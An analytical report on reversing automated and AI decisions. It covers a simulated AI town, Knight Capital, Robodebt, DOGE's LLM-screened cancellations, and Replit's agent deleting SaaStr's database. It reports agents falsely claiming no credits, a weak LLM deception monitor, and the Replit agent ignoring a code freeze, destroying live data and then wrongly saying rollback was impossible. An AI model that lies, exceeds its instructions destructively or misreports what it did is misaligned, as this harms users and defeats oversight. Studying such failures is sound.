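For the mixed town, the post reports 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by resident adds up to 237. Neither explains the difference. The paper itself attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The post also reports 55–85% agreement in the Grok town, whereas the paper describes Grok's approval as high. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) repeats the post's figure.

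The residents run by GPT-5-mini committed almost no crimes, but they failed to keep up their energy and all died within seven days. A safety test that counted only crimes would have rated them highly.

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Its residents told others that they had no credits and were about to shut down, but credit transfer records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims there, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. These counts are higher than the number of separate lies, because a lie told to five neighbours is counted five times.

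These lies were discovered because agents had no tool for altering the credit records. A language model had first searched the logs for deception, but only 12 of its 28 accusations in the mixed town proved correct. It accused some agents of fabricating thefts and fires that had really happened. An automated overseer that acted on its findings would have punished residents for reporting crimes.

### Influence between models

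Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves, but in the mixed town a Claude agent named Kade intimidated Flora and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Grok agents broke fewer rules in the mixed town, where violations made up 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours, so testing a model alone is not enough.

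Kade's case fits that conclusion, though three offences in 4,122 actions are a small change. The Grok comparison is weaker because the all-Grok figure covers ten roles, whereas Grok played only three in the mixed town, where Gemini played the conflict mediator. A fairer comparison would be between those three Grok residents and the same three characters in the all-Grok town.

### What 98% approval can mean

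Akkil and colleagues treat 55–85% approval as healthy and anything higher as a possible rubber stamp. By that standard, the Claude residents barely scrutinised proposals, even though they were instructed not to vote for everything. On the first day they passed a tax on inactive agents, which one might expect somebody to oppose. But residents could comment on a proposal and its author could revise it, so they may have settled objections before the vote.

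The voting rules make the 98% figure harder to interpret. Proposals passed automatically at the sixth yes vote, and the Claude town's 332 votes averaged 5.7 per proposal. Voting therefore probably often stopped at the sixth yes, with up to three residents never recording an opinion. The 98% leaves out some residents who might have objected.

Ten voters running on one model may also share blind spots, as the two AI managers in Project Vend did. Suppose each of the nine residents other than the proposer would wrongly approve a bad proposal one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least six of them will approve it about 0.3% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it will pass 20% of the time. For real agents with different roles and memories, the rate would be between these two figures.

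More disagreement did not bring better results. The Gemini town was in the healthy range but had the most crimes, and the mixed town debated most but lost seven residents. A more direct test of scrutiny would be to submit deliberately harmful proposals and count how many the residents reject.

### Why the results cannot rank the models

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times but published figures from only one run of each, which they considered representative. They report that the general pattern was the same across runs, which is some evidence that the differences are real. But they do not give the number of runs or the range of results, so readers cannot tell whether a run with 683 crimes was typical. The ten residents also cannot be treated as separate tests, because one punch can set off a series of reprisals. If Chen and colleagues had published only the best CEO-BENCH runs,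 GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked like a reliable manager despite its two bankruptcies.

Akkil and colleagues say that their results should not be used to rank models, although Angelo's headline ranks them. They chose cheaper models over each company's strongest. The comparison was still uneven, because Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's range and the Grok model was a version that does not reason before answering. Emergence AI has announced a second season with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4.

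### City managers in Quebec

Emergence AI gave its agents control of a town on the first day, whereas a real city would be more likely to hand over control gradually. *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?* (Jieutsa, 2026) uses scenario-based interviews with eleven Quebec city managers to explore what happens when municipal AI stops assisting decisions and starts making them. Jieutsa sees a drift towards "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise the software that runs services instead of running the services themselves. *The status quo*, Jieutsa's related work on Quebec, attributes cities' growing reliance on technology to a combination of structural factors, with no openly stated ideology behind it. If so, a city may end up delegating decisions to AI without its council ever debating whether to do so.

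For example, suppose a city uses software to recommend which streets to plough first after snow, and a supervisor checks each route. The routes are usually good, so after a winter the supervisor starts approving them all at once. The next year, the software dispatches the ploughs and the supervisor watches for alarms. When the supervisor retires, the city hires someone who knows the software but has never planned a route. That person can still switch the software off, but doesn't know enough about route planning to have meaningful control over it.

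Cities can try to keep decisions with people. In Mableton, Georgia, software tells applicants what is missing from a permit application before they submit it, which helps because eight in ten used to arrive incomplete. The city's mayor, Owens (2026), writes in *Mableton is leading AI integration with trust at the center* that such tools do not make decisions or replace the person accountable for one. But the check can still affect the outcome, because if the software wrongly reports that a drawing is missing and the applicant gives up, no official sees the case. The city receives only hundreds of applications a year, so staff could probably go back to checking them by hand.

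Oversight can also go to people who understand only part of the problem. Montreal plans to use AI to simulate and coordinate construction sites, and The Link's *Montreal AI construction hub under scrutiny* reports that an advisory committee of technology company executives will oversee it. Renee Sieber of McGill University told the newspaper that the city's construction difficulties are political, not computational. The executives may understand the software, but they are poorly placed to decide which neighbourhood should put up with roadworks.

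In *Fictions of Frontier AI in Cities*, Valdez (2026) objects that utopian and dystopian visions of superhuman AI draw attention away from limited machines already on the streets, such as grocery-delivery robots. This objection applies more to Emergence World than to Jieutsa's interviews, since officials can come to depend on quite simple software.

The two studies support different claims about real towns. A single simulated run is enough to show that a rule can fail in a particular way, as when the town hall recorded the creation of a resident who did not exist. It cannot show how often a real town would fail this way, because real residents can sue, complain to a newspaper or vote out the council. Interviews can show how managers think about delegation and what pressures they feel. But eleven managers cannot represent a province with more than 1,000 municipalities, and their answers to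 a scenario may differ from what they would do when short of staff.

A city could measure the drift more directly by recording how often staff change what the software recommends. A falling rate could mean that the software has improved or that people have stopped checking. To tell which, the city could occasionally insert a recommendation it knows to be wrong, such as a plough route that misses the hospital, and see whether anyone corrects it before the ploughs go out.

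## Knight Capital: an automated trading failure and a rollback that made it worse

On 1 August 2012, a computer program at the American brokerage Knight Capital made about four million unwanted trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program followed fixed instructions and was not an AI agent, but the case is useful for thinking about agents because regulators documented in detail how people lost control of automated financial commitments while watching them. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

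Knight handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It had delegated part of this work to a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Nobody approved the smaller orders individually, and Knight had to honor each one that was matched with a buyer or seller.

### Old code on the eighth server

The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. While Power Peg was in use, a counter made it stop when an order was complete. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, for example, it might send orders for 100 shares at a time until the counter reached 1,000. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete, but this did no harm while it stayed switched off.

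In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared the router for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched the old function on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

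The firm had one more chance to find the mistake. Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The wording may also have seemed reassuring, since an obsolete function should be disabled.

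When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges. The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and turned them into about four million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

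### Why removing the new code spread the fault

Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code because the trouble had begun on its first day of use, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This restored the earlier version of the program, which included Power Peg, so incoming orders with the flag set to "yes" activated Power Peg on those servers too.

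| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Normal handling | Power Peg starts and does not stop |
| New | Normal handling | Correct handling under the new programme |

After the rollback, flagged orders could set off the fault on all eight servers, not just the eighth. If the router spread orders evenly, the share of flagged orders at risk rose from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not report when the technicians removed the code or how much of the loss came afterwards, so how much the rollback added to the loss is unknown.

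The rollback failed because the old version had been safe only while no orders carried the flag, and the technicians restored the program without restoring that condition. Returning to the last working version is a reasonable first response to a bad update, but this rollback would have been harmless only if the technicians had first stopped the flagged orders or disconnected the router. Software for undoing an AI agent's actions has to handle the same problem whenever circumstances have changed for customers and suppliers since the state was saved.

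### The loss per minute

When the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them. The confirmed loss of $460 million works out to about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, arrived at nearly the same rate from the firm's first estimate.

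The average loss per minute measures how expensive each minute of delay turned out to be. Knight did not lose the money at that pace, because most of the loss became definite only when the firm closed its positions. Its own buying had also pushed up the prices it paid, and those prices fell when it had to sell. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

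In terms of the loss formula, Knight committed an average of $148 million a minute and could not recover about 7% of the $6.65 billion total. Many businesses would be happy to lose only 7% on a mistaken purchase, but Knight's commitments were so large that the loss nearly destroyed the firm.

### Which trades the exchange cancelled

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). In those six, it cancelled only the trades priced at least 30% above or below the opening price and let all others stand.

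Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) lists the exact price limits the exchange used to cancel trades. For the stock KWK, the exchange cancelled trades at or above $5.91, which implies an opening price of about $4.55. An investor who sold 1,000 shares at $5.90 would have kept the $5,900, while one who sold 1,000 at $5.91 would have had to return the money and take back shares worth about $4,550 if the price had returned to its opening level.

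Knight asked the SEC that weekend for relief from more of the mistaken trades, and the SEC refused. An Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News (2012) quotes the reply of Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, who wanted more flexibility, "This was an error, by any definition this was an error". Nobody disputed that the trades were mistakes, and many people on the other side had made unearned gains.

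But at ordinary prices, those people could not have known they were trading with a faulty program. Many would have spent the proceeds or resold the shares, so cancelling one trade could have left someone unable to complete the next. An exchange also cannot investigate what each party to four million trades did afterwards. A price limit is a rough substitute for that investigation, since anyone who trades 30% away from the opening price has some reason to suspect an error. Knight was also the only party that could have prevented its technology mistakes, and Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from them.

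US exchanges had adopted stricter cancellation rules after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many shares collapsed and quickly recovered. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier levels (Federal Register, 2010). The later rules set thresholds in advance. If a sharp move in a stock had triggered a circuit breaker, an automatic halt in trading, exchanges could cancel trades at least 10% away from the trigger price for stocks of up to $25. The threshold was 5% for stocks between $25 and $50, and 3% above that. These are the 2012 thresholds, which may have changed since. In a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said the clear rules gave the market certainty about which trades would stand.

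### Selling the positions and finding new capital

Because Knight could not cancel the trades, it had to offset them with new ones. The day after the failure, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the entire position at a loss of about $440 million. Infowarrior's *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, a repost of a press article, reports that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount. Selling quickly to one buyer costs more than selling gradually, but the sale ended the risk that prices would move further against a firm already short of money. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, put the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $468.1 million including related legal and professional costs.

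Knight's share price fell by 32% on the day of the failure and by another 63% the next day, to $2.58. Some partners stopped sending the firm orders. In a notice to shareholders, Knight Capital Group (2012) described a loss of confidence and a shortage of cash that would have threatened its ability to keep operating.

On 6 August a group led by the investment bank Jefferies invested $400 million in Knight, of which about $40.5 million went on fees and costs. The group received preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle* puts the new investors' stake at about 73%. The New York Stock Exchange waived the usual shareholder vote because the firm was at risk of failing. Knight merged with GETCO, one of the investors, the following July. Knight had closed the mistaken positions within about a day,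 but its earlier shareholders never regained the stake they gave up in the rescue.

### The penalty and the failed controls

The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was the greater punishment. The fine went to the US Treasury, and the order provided no payment for investors who had received worse prices because of Knight's trades.

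The Knight Capital case was the first that the SEC brought under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010 (SEC, 2013). According to the 2013 order, the rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that stop orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size or appear to be duplicates. A broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

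Knight had been subject to the rule for more than a year when its router failed. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that its controls complied.

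Knight had already had an accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticises this response as too narrow. It also concludes that a second person checking the installation, or a procedure for acting on the emails, could have prevented the August 2012 failure.

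### A limit before the trade and a person after it

Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but stopping the router took much longer. Their monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, raised no alarms and did not display the limits it was supposed to help enforce. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were accumulating in an account that held several kinds of trades, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight also had not given its technicians any guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had supervision with override, but the supervisors lacked the information and instructions to use the override in time.

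That account had a limit of $2 million. At that morning's average rate, the router would have reached it in less than a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. With a pre-trade limit, a program adds the value of each order to the firm's existing positions and pending orders before sending it, and blocks the order if the total is too high. Even a firm-wide pre-trade limit of $500 million would have stopped the router after about three and a half minutes. If Knight had then lost the same 7%, the failure would have cost about $35 million.

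A limit also has to measure the right thing. Knight had an automatic cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that customers had sent before the opening, such as the 212, and it would not have stopped a flood of orders at ordinary prices anyway. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that would have revealed the fault almost at once.

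An automatic limit set too low will block legitimate business, and someone still has to decide what to do once trading stops. After Knight's failure, firms discussed "kill switches" that would let an exchange cut off a broker whose orders were out of control. These would help when the broker's staff hesitate, though the exchange would know less than the broker about which orders were intentional.

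A person can approve the few large contracts an AI shop manager signs, but nobody could have approved each trade made by Knight's router, which made about 1,500 a second. An agent's refunds and store credits are more like those trades. A cap on them would have to work like a pre-trade limit, with a program outside the agent checking each one before it is issued and counting unspent credits toward the cap.

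## Robodebt and the US cancellations of 2025: reversing automated decisions on public money

While Knight's staff stopped a faulty program in 45 minutes, the Australian government took more than four years to stop Robodebt, a scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits that critics attacked publicly for most of that time. Robodebt applied one simple rule to hundreds of thousands of people, without an AI agent or machine learning, and the government later had to reverse the results. In 2025, US officials used language models to help choose which contracts and grants to cancel, and a court has since reversed one set of those decisions.

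### How averaging created debts

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, Mortgage Business reports. It covered benefits paid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held an annual figure. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, says it used averaging to calculate a debt when a difference between the two remained unexplained.

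Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The worker then loses the job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and claims benefits. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight. With no earnings, the worker correctly receives the full A$600 a fortnight, or A$7,800 in all.

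Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year, so the worker appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that income the benefit would have been

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200

The worker therefore appears to have received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and gets a bill for A$5,200 without owing anything.

Both sets of records in this example are accurate and show the same total earnings for the year. The error comes from assuming that the worker earned the same amount every fortnight, which is often untrue of people who need benefits for part of a year. The worker would need payslips to disprove the debt, and a letter sent in 2016 could concern wages from 2010. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage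 or distress. The scheme was supposed to exclude or help vulnerable people, but the markers identifying them in their files often lapsed.

The agency could have found the fault by checking a small random sample of debts against payslips. If one debt in ten was wrong, a sample of 50 would have included at least one wrong debt 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

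Officials knew of a legal problem with Robodebt before the scheme began. Information Age reports that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, which developed the scheme, knew of 2014 advice about the problem from the Department of Social Services. He still misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Ministers then approved it, but their approval gave little protection because they relied on a paper written by officials who had been misled.

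By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the inquiry that reported in July 2023. Early in 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an investigation. The department also hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational problems. In 2018, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department's most senior official raised concerns with its chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful, but the scheme continued for another year.

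People who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia refers to numerous decisions that rejected averaging. But each decision cancelled only the debt of the person who had appealed. The department could comply with it and still bill others using the same method, and people who paid without appealing did not benefit.

Unlike Knight's supervisors, who could not tell where the unwanted trades were coming from, the people able to stop Robodebt had been told what was wrong with it. The loss formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of their delay. The government demanded A$1.73 billion over about 52 months, or A$33 million a month. At a steady rate, about two thirds of the total, more than A$1.1 billion, would have been demanded after the end of 2016. The true rate varied, so this only indicates how much an earlier decision to stop could have prevented.

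In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The New Daily (2023) reports that a court also found the scheme unlawful that year.

### Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation

The Australian Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The New Daily reports that it recovered more than A$750 million, or just under A$2,000 per person pursued. The government had demanded nearly A$1 billion more but had not collected it.

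In 2020 the Australian government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Some of the people with these debts had probably been overpaid, so the government gave up some money it was owed. But it did not have to reconstruct the fortnightly earnings of 433,000 people, and nobody had to find old payslips to get a refund.

The New Daily puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion. Most of this must have been refunds and cancelled debts, because compensation payments were small. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, about 400,000 people received compensation in late 2022. More than half of them got less than A$300, and one in four got less than A$50.

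Refunds did not make up for the time people went without their money. Someone who paid A$2,000 in 2016 and got it back in 2020 may have borrowed or missed rent during those four years because of it. *Accountability and justice* also describes devastating emotional and psychological harm, and people who became less willing to deal with government services. A payment of A$50 would do little to repair such harm. The inquiry said the scheme "made many people feel like criminals", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

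### Findings against officials

In July 2023, the Royal Commission referred five officials and former prime minister Scott Morrison to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Morrison had been minister for social services. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its explanation that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could neither punish anyone nor compensate victims. The Point (2026) reports that the body began an investigation in April 2025.

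The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), published in March, found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the report rejects the earlier inquiry's view that he misled Cabinet and supports his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. If averaging was longstanding, the main change in 2015 was how widely the department used it.

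Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the report. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* quotes the commission's explanation that key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings. Such inquiries can establish what happened, but their evidence may be useless for punishing anyone. The Australian Public Service Commission is responsible for disciplining officials, and it received referrals about the five officials.

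Australia still has no binding rules for automated government decisions, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. A bill introduced in September 2026 would require agencies to tell people when a decision is automated, explain it and allow them to request a review. The same article describes a tool that sets how much home care older people receive and often underestimates their needs. The assessors who use it are not allowed to correct the result, even if they know what is wrong.

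### The Veterans Affairs contract list

On 26 February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit he had created to cut spending. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program that used language models to sort the contracts. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the instructions given to the models and reported on them that June.

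The program labelled a contract "munchable" (suitable for cancellation) if it was not "directly supporting patient care". Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's article, gives more of the instructions. The model had to describe who the supplier was, what it provided and who benefited, and to spare medical-records systems and other health-care technology that directly supported patients.

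The word "directly" mattered because a hospital may need a service that no patient ever sees. The model's answer on whether the hospital could manage without such a service was a guess based on the contract. ProPublica concluded that neither Lavingia, who had no background in health care or government, nor the model was equipped to make such judgements. The contracts the department cancelled included gene-sequencing devices for cancer research and tools for measuring and improving nursing care, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

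The program also made mistakes that could be spotted without medical knowledge. Truthout reports that it valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. Sorting the list by value would have revealed the repeated figure. The mistake could have affected decisions, because a reviewer trying to save money quickly has reason to start with the contracts that appear largest.

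Lavingia said he handed the list to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. But ProPublica spoke to many people in the department who could not see who made the final decisions. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department had cancelled about 600 by the time of GIJN's account. Outsiders cannot tell how carefully anyone reviewed the list without knowing how many of the 600 were on it, or why the department kept the other flagged contracts. The 30-day deadline for the whole department left little time to defend any one contract.

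Lavingia later told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans. It is unclear how many of the contracts the department has reinstated. Reinstating a contract would not make up for tests or services that patients missed while it was suspended.

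### Screening humanities grants with ChatGPT

Much more is known about the cancellations at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books and archives, because grant holders sued the government. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge, McMahon (2026), used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct how this happened.

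Outside experts, NEH staff and an advisory council normally review an application before the agency's chair decides on it. The agency had almost never taken back a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of cases, in which the recipients had broken the terms.

In early 2025, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated existing grants by how closely they related to subjects that Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. For each grant that staff had rated "not applicable", Fox gave ChatGPT the short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason, all in fewer than 120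 characters.

Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The model received only the description from the spreadsheet, and neither man read the applications. Fox used ChatGPT to check grants that staff had already considered unrelated to DEI, so this second check could add to the list of cancellations but not shorten it.

ChatGPT marked as DEI a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It also marked a study of ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the writings offer insight into Jewish thought. Two projects about veterans came close to a controlled test. ChatGPT marked the one about Chinese American veterans as DEI but not the one about veterans in West Texas.

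McMahon suggests that Fox's repeated requests may have led ChatGPT to supply reasons to cancel grants because he seemed to want them. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no. The wording of the question alone may explain the answers, since almost any work of history relates in some way to a group of people. Fox could have checked this by defining DEI, asking again and counting how many answers changed.

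### Who cancelled the grants

The law gave authority over grants to the agency's chair, then Michael McDonald. DOGE sent him the list without telling him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. On 1 April he emailed Fox that projects with no DEI component in the stated reason should continue, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency.

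McDonald noticed errors in time to stop them and had the legal authority to do so, but he acted as though he had none. Recipients had no chance to object before the decision took effect. One notice, dated 1 April, ended a grant the same day and said that "adherence to the traditional notification process is not possible". Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived, among them projects to publish the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

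At first the government gave the court only 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or keyword searches. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including Fox's spreadsheets, which listed the descriptions next to ChatGPT's answers. Few people who reject applications by hand leave such a complete record of their reasons. The spreadsheets and emails were enough to decide the case, even though some officials had used a messaging app that deleted messages automatically.

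### What the court restored

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. She answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). An agency is responsible for a model's classifications when it adopts them in an official decision.

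The cancellations would have been unlawful even if people had made the same choices on the same grounds without AI, as a parallel case suggests. Researchers at the University of California challenged the cancellation of their grants, saying agencies had searched applications for words such as "diversity". In June 2025 a court ordered the government to restore the grants. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. About $59 million in science and humanities grants must therefore continue while that case proceeds.

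In the most recent decision, on 3 December 2026, an appeals court in another related case refused to suspend a judgment that effectively bars the government from ending grants solely because of a president's current priorities (Ferrarin, 2026, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*). The government's appeal continues, and courts in different parts of the country have disagreed.

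McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices, inform every recipient and keep the money available, but she did not order it to pay anyone immediately. Withdrawing the notices also could not restore the time that two of the plaintiffs had lost. Elizabeth Kadetsky had a $60,000 grant for a book on a temple theft, and she says its terms required her to take a year's leave from her university. Her grant period was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship that depended on NEH money.

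### Agency, court and compensation

The table compares three ways of reversing these decisions. The delays run from the first debts or cancellations.

| Route | Example | Delay | What people got back | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency reversal | Robodebt debts reduced to zero in 2020 | About 5 years | Money they had repaid | Distress and years without the money |
| Court order | Humanities ruling of May 2026 | 13 months | Their grants' legal standing | Uncertain payment, lost leave and fellowships |
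| Compensation | Robodebt payments in late 2022 | About 7 years | Mostly less than A$300 | Most of the personal harm |

An agency is in the best position to act quickly because it can stop a program the same day and has the names of everyone affected. But it has to admit the mistake first, and the Australian government reduced the debts to zero only after it had lost in court and while it faced a class action. Reversal by the agency took five years, though it could have been the fastest of the three routes.

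Courts can compel an agency that will not act, but they need a case that covers everyone affected. The tribunals that rejected averaging dealt with one person at a time. McMahon could rule on all the affected grants together because DOGE had treated them alike, using the same crude method that caused so many errors. The government argued that she would have to examine whether each grant really concerned DEI. She replied that this did not matter, because DOGE had cancelled the grants for carrying the label, whether or not it was accurate. The VA contracts would be harder to reverse together, because unidentified people chose from the program's list for unpublished reasons.

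A researcher who wins a free speech challenge to a cancelled grant may still have to argue about payment in a different court. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that the ordinary federal courts can hear challenges based on free speech, whereas disputes about the grant as a contract belong in a separate court for claims against the government.

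Compensation is the only one of the three meant to make up for harm beyond the original sum. It is also the slowest, because someone has to establish the harm and agree on an amount. The small Robodebt payments show how little each person may receive when hundreds of thousands share a settlement.

A mass decision is easiest to reverse before it takes effect. McMahon's temporary order in 2025 stopped the government from spending the humanities money on anything else, so the money was still available when she ruled. A 30-day notice period would have offered similar protection without a lawsuit, and at little cost, since the unpaid money would have stayed with the agency. Recipients could have used that time to point out the errors in ChatGPT's answers. Katalin Balog, a philosopher whose grant ran through 2025 and who says it required her to take leave from teaching, would have had a month to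 look for other income.

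## Software that undoes an agent's actions

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit, a service for writing and hosting software, deleted the live database of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app by telling the agent what he wanted. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to leave the code alone, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

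The agent ran queries, got empty results and then issued commands that destroyed the data. No technical barrier stopped it, because the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin had also not realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live records.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. That was false, and Lemkin got the data back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while Vanlightly, in an essay on repairing agents' mistakes, writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and performed the rollback. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, described a rollback that also reverses database changes, but the agent had no access to that documentation, so its answer was a guess. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit apps, typically keeps their history for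 up to seven days, so an owner who believes such an answer for longer than that may no longer be able to recover the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. According to release notes dated 1 August (Replit, 2025), the agent could now also read the company's documentation. Separating the databases matters most, because it keeps the agent away from live data whatever the agent concludes. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode amounts to a real freeze.

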